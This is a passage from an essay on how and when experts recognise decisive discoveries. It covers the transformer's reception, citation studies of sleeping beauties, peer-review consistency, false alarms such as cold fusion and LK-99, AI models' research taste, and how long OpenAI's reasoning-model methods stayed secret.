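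More than tripling the number of weights had raised the BLEU score by 0.6 of a point. Anyone extrapolating from those scores would have expected a much larger network to translate slightly better, despite needing much more computation. Training data was also limited. The German experiments used 4.5 million pairs of translated sentences, and the supply of existing translations was finite. BLEU measures only translation quality, so the scores could not have shown abilities outside translation.

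In *AI Transformed*, an interview with the education company DeepLearning.AI, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, recalled being pleasantly surprised by how well transfer learning worked. Transfer learning means training a network on one task and then reusing what it has learned on others. His recollection is fairly good evidence that even the transformer's inventors had not foreseen how well it would work.

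### OpenAI's head start

OpenAI had been looking for transfer learning. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and then its chief scientist, had helped build AlexNet and had worked at Google. In HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, conducted shortly before the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, he said it was clear to him and his colleagues "literally the next day" that the transformer overcame the weaknesses of recurrent networks, and that OpenAI switched to it right away.

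This recollection came nearly six years later, from someone whose company had profited enormously from being right, and "the next day" may really have been a few weeks of reading and testing. But OpenAI published a language model built on the transformer in June 2018, one year after the paper, which would have been hard to do without starting early.

Sutskever also explained why his group was ready. From its earliest days, OpenAI had explored the idea that a network that predicts the next word well enough will have to learn a great deal about language and the world. If that were true, a network could learn from the vast supply of ordinary text without people labeling it. His group had been testing the idea on recurrent networks, which he said "were not up to the task". An experiment that OpenAI published in April 2017, two months before the transformer paper, supports this part of his account.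 In it, a recurrent network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained it to do that.

OpenAI therefore already had a problem for the transformer to solve, much as surgeons did for X-rays. The new design gave translation researchers a way to translate better with less computation. It also removed the obstacle to an experiment that Sutskever's group already wanted to run. They did not know how the experiment would come out, and Sutskever does not claim that they foresaw GPT-3. He says the model worked better, so they made it bigger, and then kept making it bigger.

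### From GPT to ChatGPT

The sequence of models that followed shows how much had been invisible in 2017:

| Date | Model | Weights | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google's largest translation transformer | 213 million | Better translation with less computation |
| June 2018 | OpenAI's GPT | 117 million | After learning to predict the next word in thousands of books, it adapted to many language tasks with little extra training |
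| October 2018 | Google's BERT | 340 million | After learning to fill in hidden words, it set records on 11 language tests |
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Wrote several coherent paragraphs on a given subject |
| May 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | 175 billion | Performed new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training |
| November 2022 | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Undisclosed | Answered the general public in conversation |

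GPT had fewer weights than the largest transformer of 2017. It was an advance because OpenAI trained it on raw text instead of translated sentences. BERT used a related idea, and after it appeared, most researchers in natural language processing rebuilt their systems around transformers already trained on large amounts of text. The field made this change within two years of the original paper.

GPT-3 was the first model to show how much scaling alone could yield. It had more than 800 times as many weights as the largest 2017 transformer, and OpenAI used more than 13,000 times as much computation to train it. GPT-3 could translate, though nobody had trained it specifically to do so, and it could also do arithmetic and write simple programs. These abilities appeared only after somebody had paid for the experiment. The hindsight view of breakthroughs fits this part of the story well, because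 the abilities depended on a new training method and an enormous budget, and neither existed in June 2017.

Even OpenAI seems not to have expected ChatGPT's success. Elad Gil, a technology investor, recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that people who worked on ChatGPT had released it around Thanksgiving with little fanfare and hadn't presented it as an important part of the company's future. His host, John Collison, agreed that the success was clearly a surprise. Gil's account is secondhand, but the timing supports it, since few companies would choose that week to launch what they expected to be their main product.

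By 2020 specialists had good reason to judge the transformer decisive. The public didn't notice what the technology could do until the end of 2022, and most people then noticed ChatGPT rather than the design it was built on. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, had received more than 100,000 citations by March 2024, according to NVIDIA.

### Whether the field could have managed without it

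At the 2024 reunion Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the authors that "everything that we're enjoying today can be traced back to that moment". Shazeer was more modest about his invention. He compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and the transformer to internal combustion. The industrial revolution could have happened on steam, he said, though it would have been "a pain".

Shazeer's comparison implies that the transformer sped up progress that would have happened anyway. Whether that makes it decisive depends on how long the delay would have been without it. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that the transformer was worth one to three and a half years of normal progress in algorithms. The true delay could have been longer, because recurrent networks compute in steps that must happen in order, so training one on thousands of times more text might have taken years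 on any number of chips. It could also have been shorter, because Facebook's convolutional design had already removed many of those sequential steps.

Shazeer's view deserves weight because he is an expert with no reason to understate his own work. But nobody has run the comparison at the scale that matters, since laboratories stopped investing heavily in large recurrent networks once the transformer was available.

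### Why Google waited

Google employed the transformer's inventors, had data centers and its own AI chips, and released the code publicly in 2017. Explanations of why it did not produce something like ChatGPT first were mostly given in hindsight, and they conflict.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, that the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little after the paper came out. He said Google "didn't take it all that seriously" and did not necessarily pay for the computing power to scale it up. He added that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, and credited OpenAI with a "super smart insight" for going ahead.

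Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that people misunderstand this history. He said Google's researchers had built the transformer to improve translation, and the company used it immediately in its search engine. BERT and a later model called MUM produced some of the biggest jumps in search quality of that period. He also said Google had conceived a product like ChatGPT, an internal chatbot named LaMDA, which one Google engineer came to believe was sentient. Google offered the public a restricted version in 2022, but Pichai said the version he had seen was too toxic to release in full.

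Pichai and Brin are partly talking about different things. Pichai is right that Google acted on the uses of the transformer that were plain in 2017. Illia Polosukhin, another co-author, remembered it entering Google Translate in 2018, according to NBC DFW, and Google announced in October 2019 that it was using BERT in search. The search change came more than two years after the paper, so "immediately" is generous, but that is quick for a product with billions of users. Brin is talking about what the transformer could become if a company scaled it up, and Pichai offers no evidence that Google committed to that early.

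Pichai was running the company at the time and is defending his own record. Brin's admission is more credible because it reflects badly on a company he helped to run in 2017, but he was speaking three years after ChatGPT's release, when hindsight could make an ordinary decision about research budgets look like a blunder.

Pichai acknowledged that Google may have missed a sign of progress that OpenAI saw. He suggested that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and later GPT-4 may have been easier to see in code than in ordinary language. OpenAI saw it in code through its work with GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. If he is right, the two companies judged similar technology differently because they were testing it on different tasks.

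For LaMDA, the evidence points more to a failure to act. Google presented it to the public in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, so its managers knew by then that a transformer could hold a conversation. They were held back partly because LaMDA's training was incomplete. Pichai said that Google had not put a complete version of LaMDA through training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better ones. Sutskever said that this step taught ChatGPT to behave, after its earlier training had taught it about the world.

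Google also had more to lose. Polosukhin, who left in 2017 to start his own company, said that OpenAI had very little to lose by comparison. He thought it made no sense for Google to launch anything other than "a $1 billion idea", and he considered many of its security procedures justified. A false or offensive answer that would only embarrass a small laboratory could damage the search business that paid for Google's research. A cautious manager could therefore have fully understood the transformer and still decided not to release a chatbot.

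ChatGPT led Google to open its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI's release. Google could move that fast because it already had most of the technology. It was under pressure to do so because users were turning to ChatGPT for answers they used to get from Google's search engine.

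## How often experts pick out important work early

The double helix, the transistor, backpropagation and the transformer are famous because they succeeded, so they show only how long recognition took in those four cases. Estimating how often specialists praise work that comes to nothing, or how many important papers go uncited for decades, requires large samples that include the failures. A few research groups have collected such samples, and most measure importance by counting citations.

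### Sleeping beauties

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for delayed recognition in 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, some of them more than a century old. Earlier researchers had set cutoffs, such as ten quiet years followed by a certain number of citations, and the results depended heavily on the cutoffs they chose. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, the beauty coefficient:

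B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), added up from t = 0 to t = tₘ

Here cₜ is the number of citations in the paper's t-th year, and tₘ is the year in which its citations peak. A straight line from the first year's count to the peak has height ℓₜ in year t. The score adds up the paper's shortfall from that line each year, with less weight on years when people were already citing it.

An invented paper shows the arithmetic. It peaks in its fourth year with 12 citations:

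| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Shortfall divided by citations (or by 1, if there are none) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 11.5. A paper that also had 15 citations but received 12 of them in its first year would score 0. One that received no citations until 50 years after publication, when it got 100, would score 2,450 and rank fourteenth on Ke and colleagues' list.

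Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Most papers score low, but the scores rise without a gap to 11,600, and the researchers concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. That conclusion depends on what counts as a high score. The top 1% of papers, about 224,000, starts at a score of about 33. A paper with no citations for ten years and eight in the next scores 36, but eight citations are too few to suggest a breakthrough. Only 1,000 papers, or one in 22,000, score 318 or more.

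Studies with fixed cutoffs make long delays in recognition look very rare. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers that received no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged five or more citations a year over the next two years. For medical papers with few or no early citations, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of a later surge in citations at about one in a thousand. But these odds are for all ignored papers, most of which are unimportant, so the share of important papers that were ignored at first could be far higher.

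Several papers near the top of Ke and colleagues' list clearly drew little attention until a later development made them useful. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a way to make graphite oxide. Citations took off in 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as chemists looked for cheap ways to make it. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, so the specialists who could have read them when they came out were often not the people who eventually needed them.

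Citations can also make recognized work look neglected. Irving Langmuir's 1916 paper on solids and liquids is on the list, with an awakening in 2003, yet Langmuir won the 1932 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his research on surfaces. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Their paper is fourteenth on the list, and its listed awakening is 1994, but Niels Bohr published a reply within months, and the *New York Times* had reported the argument before the paper was in print. Physicists noticed the paper at once but took decades to find a use for it. Ke and colleagues warn against comparing scores across fields and periods, because citation habits differ.

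### What journals turned away

Editors and referees have to judge a paper before anyone has cited it. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to referees, and papers with poor referee scores received fewer than papers with good ones. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

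Journals like these reject more than nine in ten submissions, and an editor who accepted 7% of manuscripts at random would miss all fourteen papers about 36% of the time (0.93¹⁴). The editors did show real skill across the whole pile, but the result suggests that this skill did little to help them find the very best papers. It doesn't show that they are biased against great papers.

A smaller study found more evidence that editors choose well. According to *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, papers that the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* accepted averaged 34.4 citations, while those it rejected and other journals later published averaged 13.7. Part of that gap probably comes from the journal's own readership. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains that such comparisons are hard because rejected papers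 come out later, often after revision, and authors like to cite prominent journals. Acceptance itself therefore raises a paper's citation count, which makes editors look more skilful than they are. This advantage also makes the fourteen papers in Siler's study more impressive, since they overtook papers published in a famous journal.

Rejected papers are usually published elsewhere, but later and in less prestigious journals. *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* reports that 94% of 1,021 manuscripts the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie* rejected from its 2000 submissions later appeared in other journals.

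Journals first rejected some research that later won a Nobel Prize. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) lists 24 laureates who had trouble with editors or referees over their prize-winning work, and 19 who met resistance from other scientists. More than 500 people had won science Nobels by then, so the documented cases are a small minority, though they would not include laureates who never reported such trouble. Nobel-winning papers can also have few citations at first for harmless reasons, as Bednorz and Müller's paper on superconductivity did.

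The wait for a Nobel Prize has grown. Santo Fortunato, a physicist who studies science, reported in *Nature* in 2014 that only about 11% of physics prizes before 1940 came more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with 60% since 1985. Physicists may not be taking longer to recognize important work, because at most three people can share a year's prize and the queue of deserving work has lengthened. All studies of laureates, like the four famous cases, are also flawed because they leave out promising ideas that failed.

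### Two committees, the same papers

If experts could recognize a paper's importance by reading it, two groups of them should usually agree. Cortes and Lawrence tested this in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS (then called NIPS), the conference that later accepted the transformer paper. They picked about 10% of the submissions at random, 170 papers, and had two independent committees judge each one (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

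Two committees reviewing the same papers reached different decisions on about 26% of them, according to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), while random decisions would have differed on 37.5%. Each committee accepts about 25 of every 100 papers, so if they disagree on 26, about 13 of the first committee's 25 choices are papers the second would have rejected. About half of the conference's accepted papers would therefore have been different with other reviewers. The estimate is rough because few papers were reviewed by both committees. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) gives a range of 38% to 64% for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept, compared with 25% by chance.

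NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that again about half the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. The organizers did not tell the committees which papers were duplicates. They accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw, which let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected.

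In 2014 the two committees' scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.546, so one committee's scores accounted for about 30% of the variation in the other's. Cortes and Lawrence later found that among accepted papers, scores had almost no relation to citations (a correlation of 0.051). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out the best.

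Part of that contrast is statistical, because accepted papers all have high scores and any link looks weaker over a narrow range of scores. The reviewers were also judging whether a paper was good enough for a conference, not whether it would change the field. Even so, the finding matches what happened at the medical journals. Experts can remove much of the weak work, but their rankings of the remaining papers are a poor guide to what will matter.

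### What diplomats marked as important

Diplomats also have to judge importance before the outcome is known, and their ministries keep even the reports on matters that came to nothing. Risi and colleagues studied 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, about one in 1,100, for the official published record of American foreign policy.

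To estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, two historians picked out 22 labels that officials had attached to cables, such as a secrecy grade or a tag asking for the president's attention, and gave each a positive or negative weight. The score did carry information. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events, including the Iranian revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. When Risi and colleagues mixed the historians' choices with an equal number of other cables, the score separated the two groups well. It did much worse on the full collection. They also trained a program on the cables of 1973 to 1978, including their text, and let it pick from those of 1979:

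| 1979 cables | Diplomats' labels | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Picked as important | 770 | 200 |
| Picked, and chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Picked, but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen by historians, but missed | 151 | 141 |

Historians wanted only about 2% of the cables that diplomats had flagged with their labels. That is about 40 times better than picking at random, but the diplomats failed to flag nine in ten of the cables that mattered. A computer program was right more often but missed almost as many. One cable it missed came from a review of the policy against hiring gay people. Officials had filed it as an administrative matter, and it mattered to historians only because of later developments in gay rights.

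The study probably understates the diplomats' foresight. Events that seemed important produced many cables, but historians needed only a few of them. Of the program's 173 apparent mistakes, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct picks. The labels are also an imperfect record of what officials thought was important, since they also mark cables secret to protect sources. However, the historians who chose the weights already knew how the 1970s had turned out, which may have raised the score.

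Risi and colleagues concluded that Danto was largely right about the difficulty of knowing history as it happens. Their results also show that the difficulty comes from the number of unimportant cables, which was larger in the full archive than in the small, balanced sample. The diplomats' judgment was the same in both.

### False alarms

Science also has false alarms like those 753 cables. These are results that people hailed as decisive but that turned out not to be, and hardly anyone counts them. Three well-known ones ended in different ways and at different speeds.

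On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode, and the apparatus seemed to give off more heat than they could explain. Laboratories around the world dropped other work to try it, as they had with the new superconductors two years before. Within about two weeks, before specialists had accepted the result, Utah's legislature voted $5 million for research. By early May, groups at Caltech and MIT had reported finding neither the heat nor the radiation that fusion should produce, and in November a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of fusion.

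In July 2023 a group in Seoul reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, phosphorus, oxygen and a little copper, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. Videos of a fragment half floating above a magnet spread quickly online. Within about four weeks other laboratories had explained these apparent signs of superconductivity. The drop in resistance came from copper sulfide, an impurity, and the fragment half floated because of ordinary magnetism. Laboratories also found that pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators.

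Both claims answered questions that physicists had already asked, so a laboratory with the right materials could show that they were wrong. A new tool can fade without anybody refuting it. In late 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published a design called capsule networks, which groups artificial neurons so that together they represent an object's position and angle as well as its presence. Hinton was by then the most famous person in the field, and both *Wired* and the *New York Times* covered the work, which was presented at the same December conference as the transformer. Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits, but on small color photographs their error rate was about 10.6%, when the best conventional networks were below 4%.

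"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" (2017) cautiously compared capsules to an earlier approach to speech recognition that had needed many more small insights before it beat the established one. Those insights have not come for capsules, and today's leading AI systems do not use them. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two researchers at Google, pointed out that capsule networks ran badly on existing chips and software, which engineers had tuned for conventional designs. The lack of suitable chips and software may therefore explain part of the failure. Nine years on, capsule networks look like a false alarm, though backpropagation also looked like one in 1995.

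### One decisive paper in 100,000

Experts' enthusiasm for new work is so often misplaced partly because decisive results are so rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a field publishes 100,000 papers, of which one is decisive. Its specialists are excellent and would flag a decisive paper 90% of the time, but they also flag 100 of the other 99,999, an error rate of about one in a thousand.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
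|---|---|---|
| The decisive paper | 0.9 on average | 0.1 on average |
| The other 99,999 papers | 100 | 99,899 |

Of every 100.9 papers flagged, 0.9 are decisive, or about 0.9%. The same specialists would seem brilliant to someone who looked only at the decisive papers, nine in ten of which they had spotted, and gullible to someone who looked only at the flags. Histories of breakthroughs give the first impression, and skeptics who have sat through many announcements tend to hold the second view.

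The flags are still very useful. A flagged paper has about a one in 112 chance of being decisive, compared with one in 100,000 before it was flagged. A reader can get through the 101 flagged papers but not all 100,000, and there is a 90% chance that the decisive one is among the 101.

Further checks quickly reduce the number of candidate papers. If a replication or a larger experiment passes 90% of decisive results and 5% of the others, a paper that survives one such check has about a 14% chance of being decisive. After a second check, this rises to about 74%, but the chance that the specialists have kept the right paper falls from 90% before the checks to 73%. Physicists did something like this in 1986, when most waited for the Tokyo group before changing their plans. These figures assume that the checks are independent, which is often too optimistic. Two small experiments can both miss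 an effect that appears only at large scale, or both be misled by the same impurity.

### Whether AI models judge research better

AI models can read 100,000 papers, so they would be valuable as judges even if they were only as good as specialists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models in August on proposals for AI safety research. Claude wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher, after discussion, confidently scored one at least two points above the other, and a model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

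The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst agreed on about 41%, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers' scores agreed with the label an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, so even the best was barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

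Baig and colleagues found some simple causes. Changing the order in which a model saw two proposals shifted its stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the instructions told them to ignore. When the two proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time.

The humans' performance is also less solid than 77% suggests. Before discussion and without the confidence filter, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They had about six minutes per proposal for their first scores. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research turned out to matter, so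 a model with better foresight than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

A much larger study found similar weaknesses in other sciences. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. When AI models rated the same ideas, they agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the human ratings agreed with scientists almost as often as peer reviewers agree with each other, but this may be a modest achievement, given how little the NeurIPS committees agreed. The scientists also favored ideas that resembled their own and preferred likely ideas to novel ones, so a model trained on their ratings would probably overlook work like Mendel's too.

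AI models are much better at designing experiments for a chosen problem than at choosing the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open problems in AI research and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate program coded. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power, a 2.3-fold advantage, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, a study of political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to pick better questions. Unlike choosing a problem, choosing an experiment for a fixed problem gives quick feedback.

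*TastyBench* has models forecast impact directly by ranking papers on how fast their citations later grew. The LessWrong post reporting the result is titled *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*. A commenter there asked whether a human researcher could score well on the same measure, and until that is known, "superhuman" doesn't mean much. Sleeping beauties aren't cited quickly at first, so a model that did well on this test might be worse than average at finding them.

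These tests are unreliable when a model has read the later literature, because it already knows which papers became famous. Telling it to ignore that knowledge is unlikely to work any better than it did with Fischhoff's students. Testers can avoid this problem by using papers that came out after the model's training ended, but those papers are at most a year or two old. Nobody will know for decades whether today's models can pick out important work that scientists now overlook.

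Scores on pairs also overstate how well any judge would do in practice, just as the diplomats' labels looked best in the balanced sample. Suppose a judge picks a decisive paper over an ordinary one 60% of the time, the rate at which Fable 5 picked the better proposal in TASTE. In a field of 100,000 papers, that judge would rank about 40,000 ordinary papers above the decisive one. A judge who was right 77% of the time would still rank about 23,000 above it. A decisive paper may stand out more clearly than a good proposal, but it would have to stand out far more for either judge to put it on a list short enough to read.

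## Discoveries made inside companies and kept private

The editors and committees who misjudged papers were at least able to read them. Watson and Crick published eight weeks after they worked out the base pairs, Bell kept the transistor secret for six and a half months, and Google put the transformer online for anyone to copy. AI companies now publish much less about their best methods, so the people best placed to recognize a new idea often work for the company that has it and have agreed to keep it confidential. Everyone else learns of it only after a disclosure lag, the time between a result and its becoming known outside the organization that found it. Reasoning models are the best-documented recent case.

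### What leaked about Q*

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within a week. On November 22, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The sources connected the letter with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), whose model could reportedly solve some grade-school math problems. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do.

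Other evidence casts doubt on the letter's role. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board never received such a letter. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the board acted because it had lost trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. When asked about Q* in an interview at the end of November 2023, just after his return, Altman declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak", which confirms that something leaked but not what.

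The best evidence that insiders thought they had found something is a remark Altman made before his firing. At a conference in San Francisco on November 16, he said that OpenAI had four times pushed "the veil of ignorance back and the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. He did not mention Q*, and chief executives often describe their companies' work in such terms.

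Outsiders knew little about OpenAI's Q* project beyond its name, a rumor that it had caused alarm, and its reported ability to do grade-school math, much of which existing chatbots could already do. Many guessed from the name that Q* combined a learning method called Q-learning with a search method called A*. LeCun told his followers to ignore a "deluge of complete nonsense" about it and guessed that OpenAI was working on planning. Rival specialists had noticed the project but had no way to verify the result or judge its importance.

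### The method behind o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. Reuters had reported in July that Strawberry, the project behind it, was formerly called Q*. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Q*, so the link between o1-preview and Q* rests on press reports.

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers teach it to do this well with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a program rewards the successful ones. In simplified form, the training goes like this:

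1. Pick a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a math problem with a known solution.
2. Have the model write, say, 16 separate solutions, with all their steps.
3. Check only the final answers. Suppose 4 are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25.
4. Compare each attempt with that average. Right answers get 0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25.
5. Use backpropagation to make the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, then move on to another problem.

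Over many problems, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking its work or abandoning a method that isn't working. Nobody has to write those habits down.

OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard qualifying exam for the US math olympiad, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. The company also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish the details of how it trained the model. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

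DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed a reasoning model of its own on November 20, 2024. Two months later it released the finished model, R1, for anyone to download, along with a paper explaining how to train one. In the paper's simplest experiment, a model rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting went from 15.6% to 71% on the same AIME problems. DeepSeek's researchers also described what had failed, including a form of tree search. Many people had imagined Q* as something similar, so the rumors may have pointed some researchers in the wrong direction.

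Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek a few days later for having "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen had little reason to flatter a competitor, so this is good evidence that R1's method resembled OpenAI's.

### How long the secret lasted

Nobody outside OpenAI knows when its researchers first had the result. Counting from the press reports of November 2023 gives these minimum lags:

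| What outsiders learned | Date | Time since the Q* reports |
|---|---|---|
| That OpenAI had a project its researchers found exciting | November 2023 | None |
| That the method worked, from a model they could use | September 2024 | 10 months |
| How to build such a model | January 2025 | 14 months |

The lag for rival laboratories was shorter than the bottom row suggests. DeepSeek had a working model ten weeks after OpenAI demonstrated o1, and Google released one in December 2024. Both companies did this without knowing how OpenAI had trained o1. They may have started before September, but they at least learned from o1 that the approach was worth a large investment. The public could use the method's results long before academics and alignment researchers could study how it worked.

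DeepSeek published work on reinforcement learning for math in February 2024, and OpenAI had published a paper in May 2023 about rewarding a model for each correct step of a solution. This public work supports the view that several groups are usually close to the same result, and makes it unlikely that OpenAI could have kept reasoning models to itself for many years.

Copying reasoning models took less time than getting their full benefit. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a discussion thread running since 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), compared companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did the same only in late 2025, although it had released its first reasoning model that February.

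### When the change of pace became measurable

Anyone who tried o1 in September 2024 could see that it was better at math than earlier models. It took longer to establish that AI was improving faster in general, because a trend can only be seen across several models.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for that. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update, reports that more data confirmed the speedup. For recent models the length was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

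Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each one predicted the results of later models. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

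The fourth measure showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, and developers had not concentrated on that kind of work. The other three mostly cover math and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest because programs can check answers. Epoch AI warned that other abilities may not have improved as fast.

The first hint in outside measurements came six months after o1's release, and strong evidence came about a year after that. By then reasoning models were standard products. Tracking trends is still useful after an insight has spread, but here it confirmed a change that specialists had already acted on.

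### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has since disclosed a measure that outsiders could not have calculated. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of an enormous amount of text. Developers call each piece a token, which is usually a word or part of one. The pretraining loss is the network's loss on unseen text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

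Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Suppose these probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is the average, 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers also express the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is about 2.15, so the model's uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

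Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on November 22, 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) described modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data, and proposed loss as a shared yardstick for safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the figures, with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

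If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it about 47%. That looks like a minor improvement. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. An outsider who saw the loss fall to 0.76 would have known that the models were improving, but not that they were about to solve famous problems.

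METR analyzed the 13 models in the record two days after OpenAI published it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

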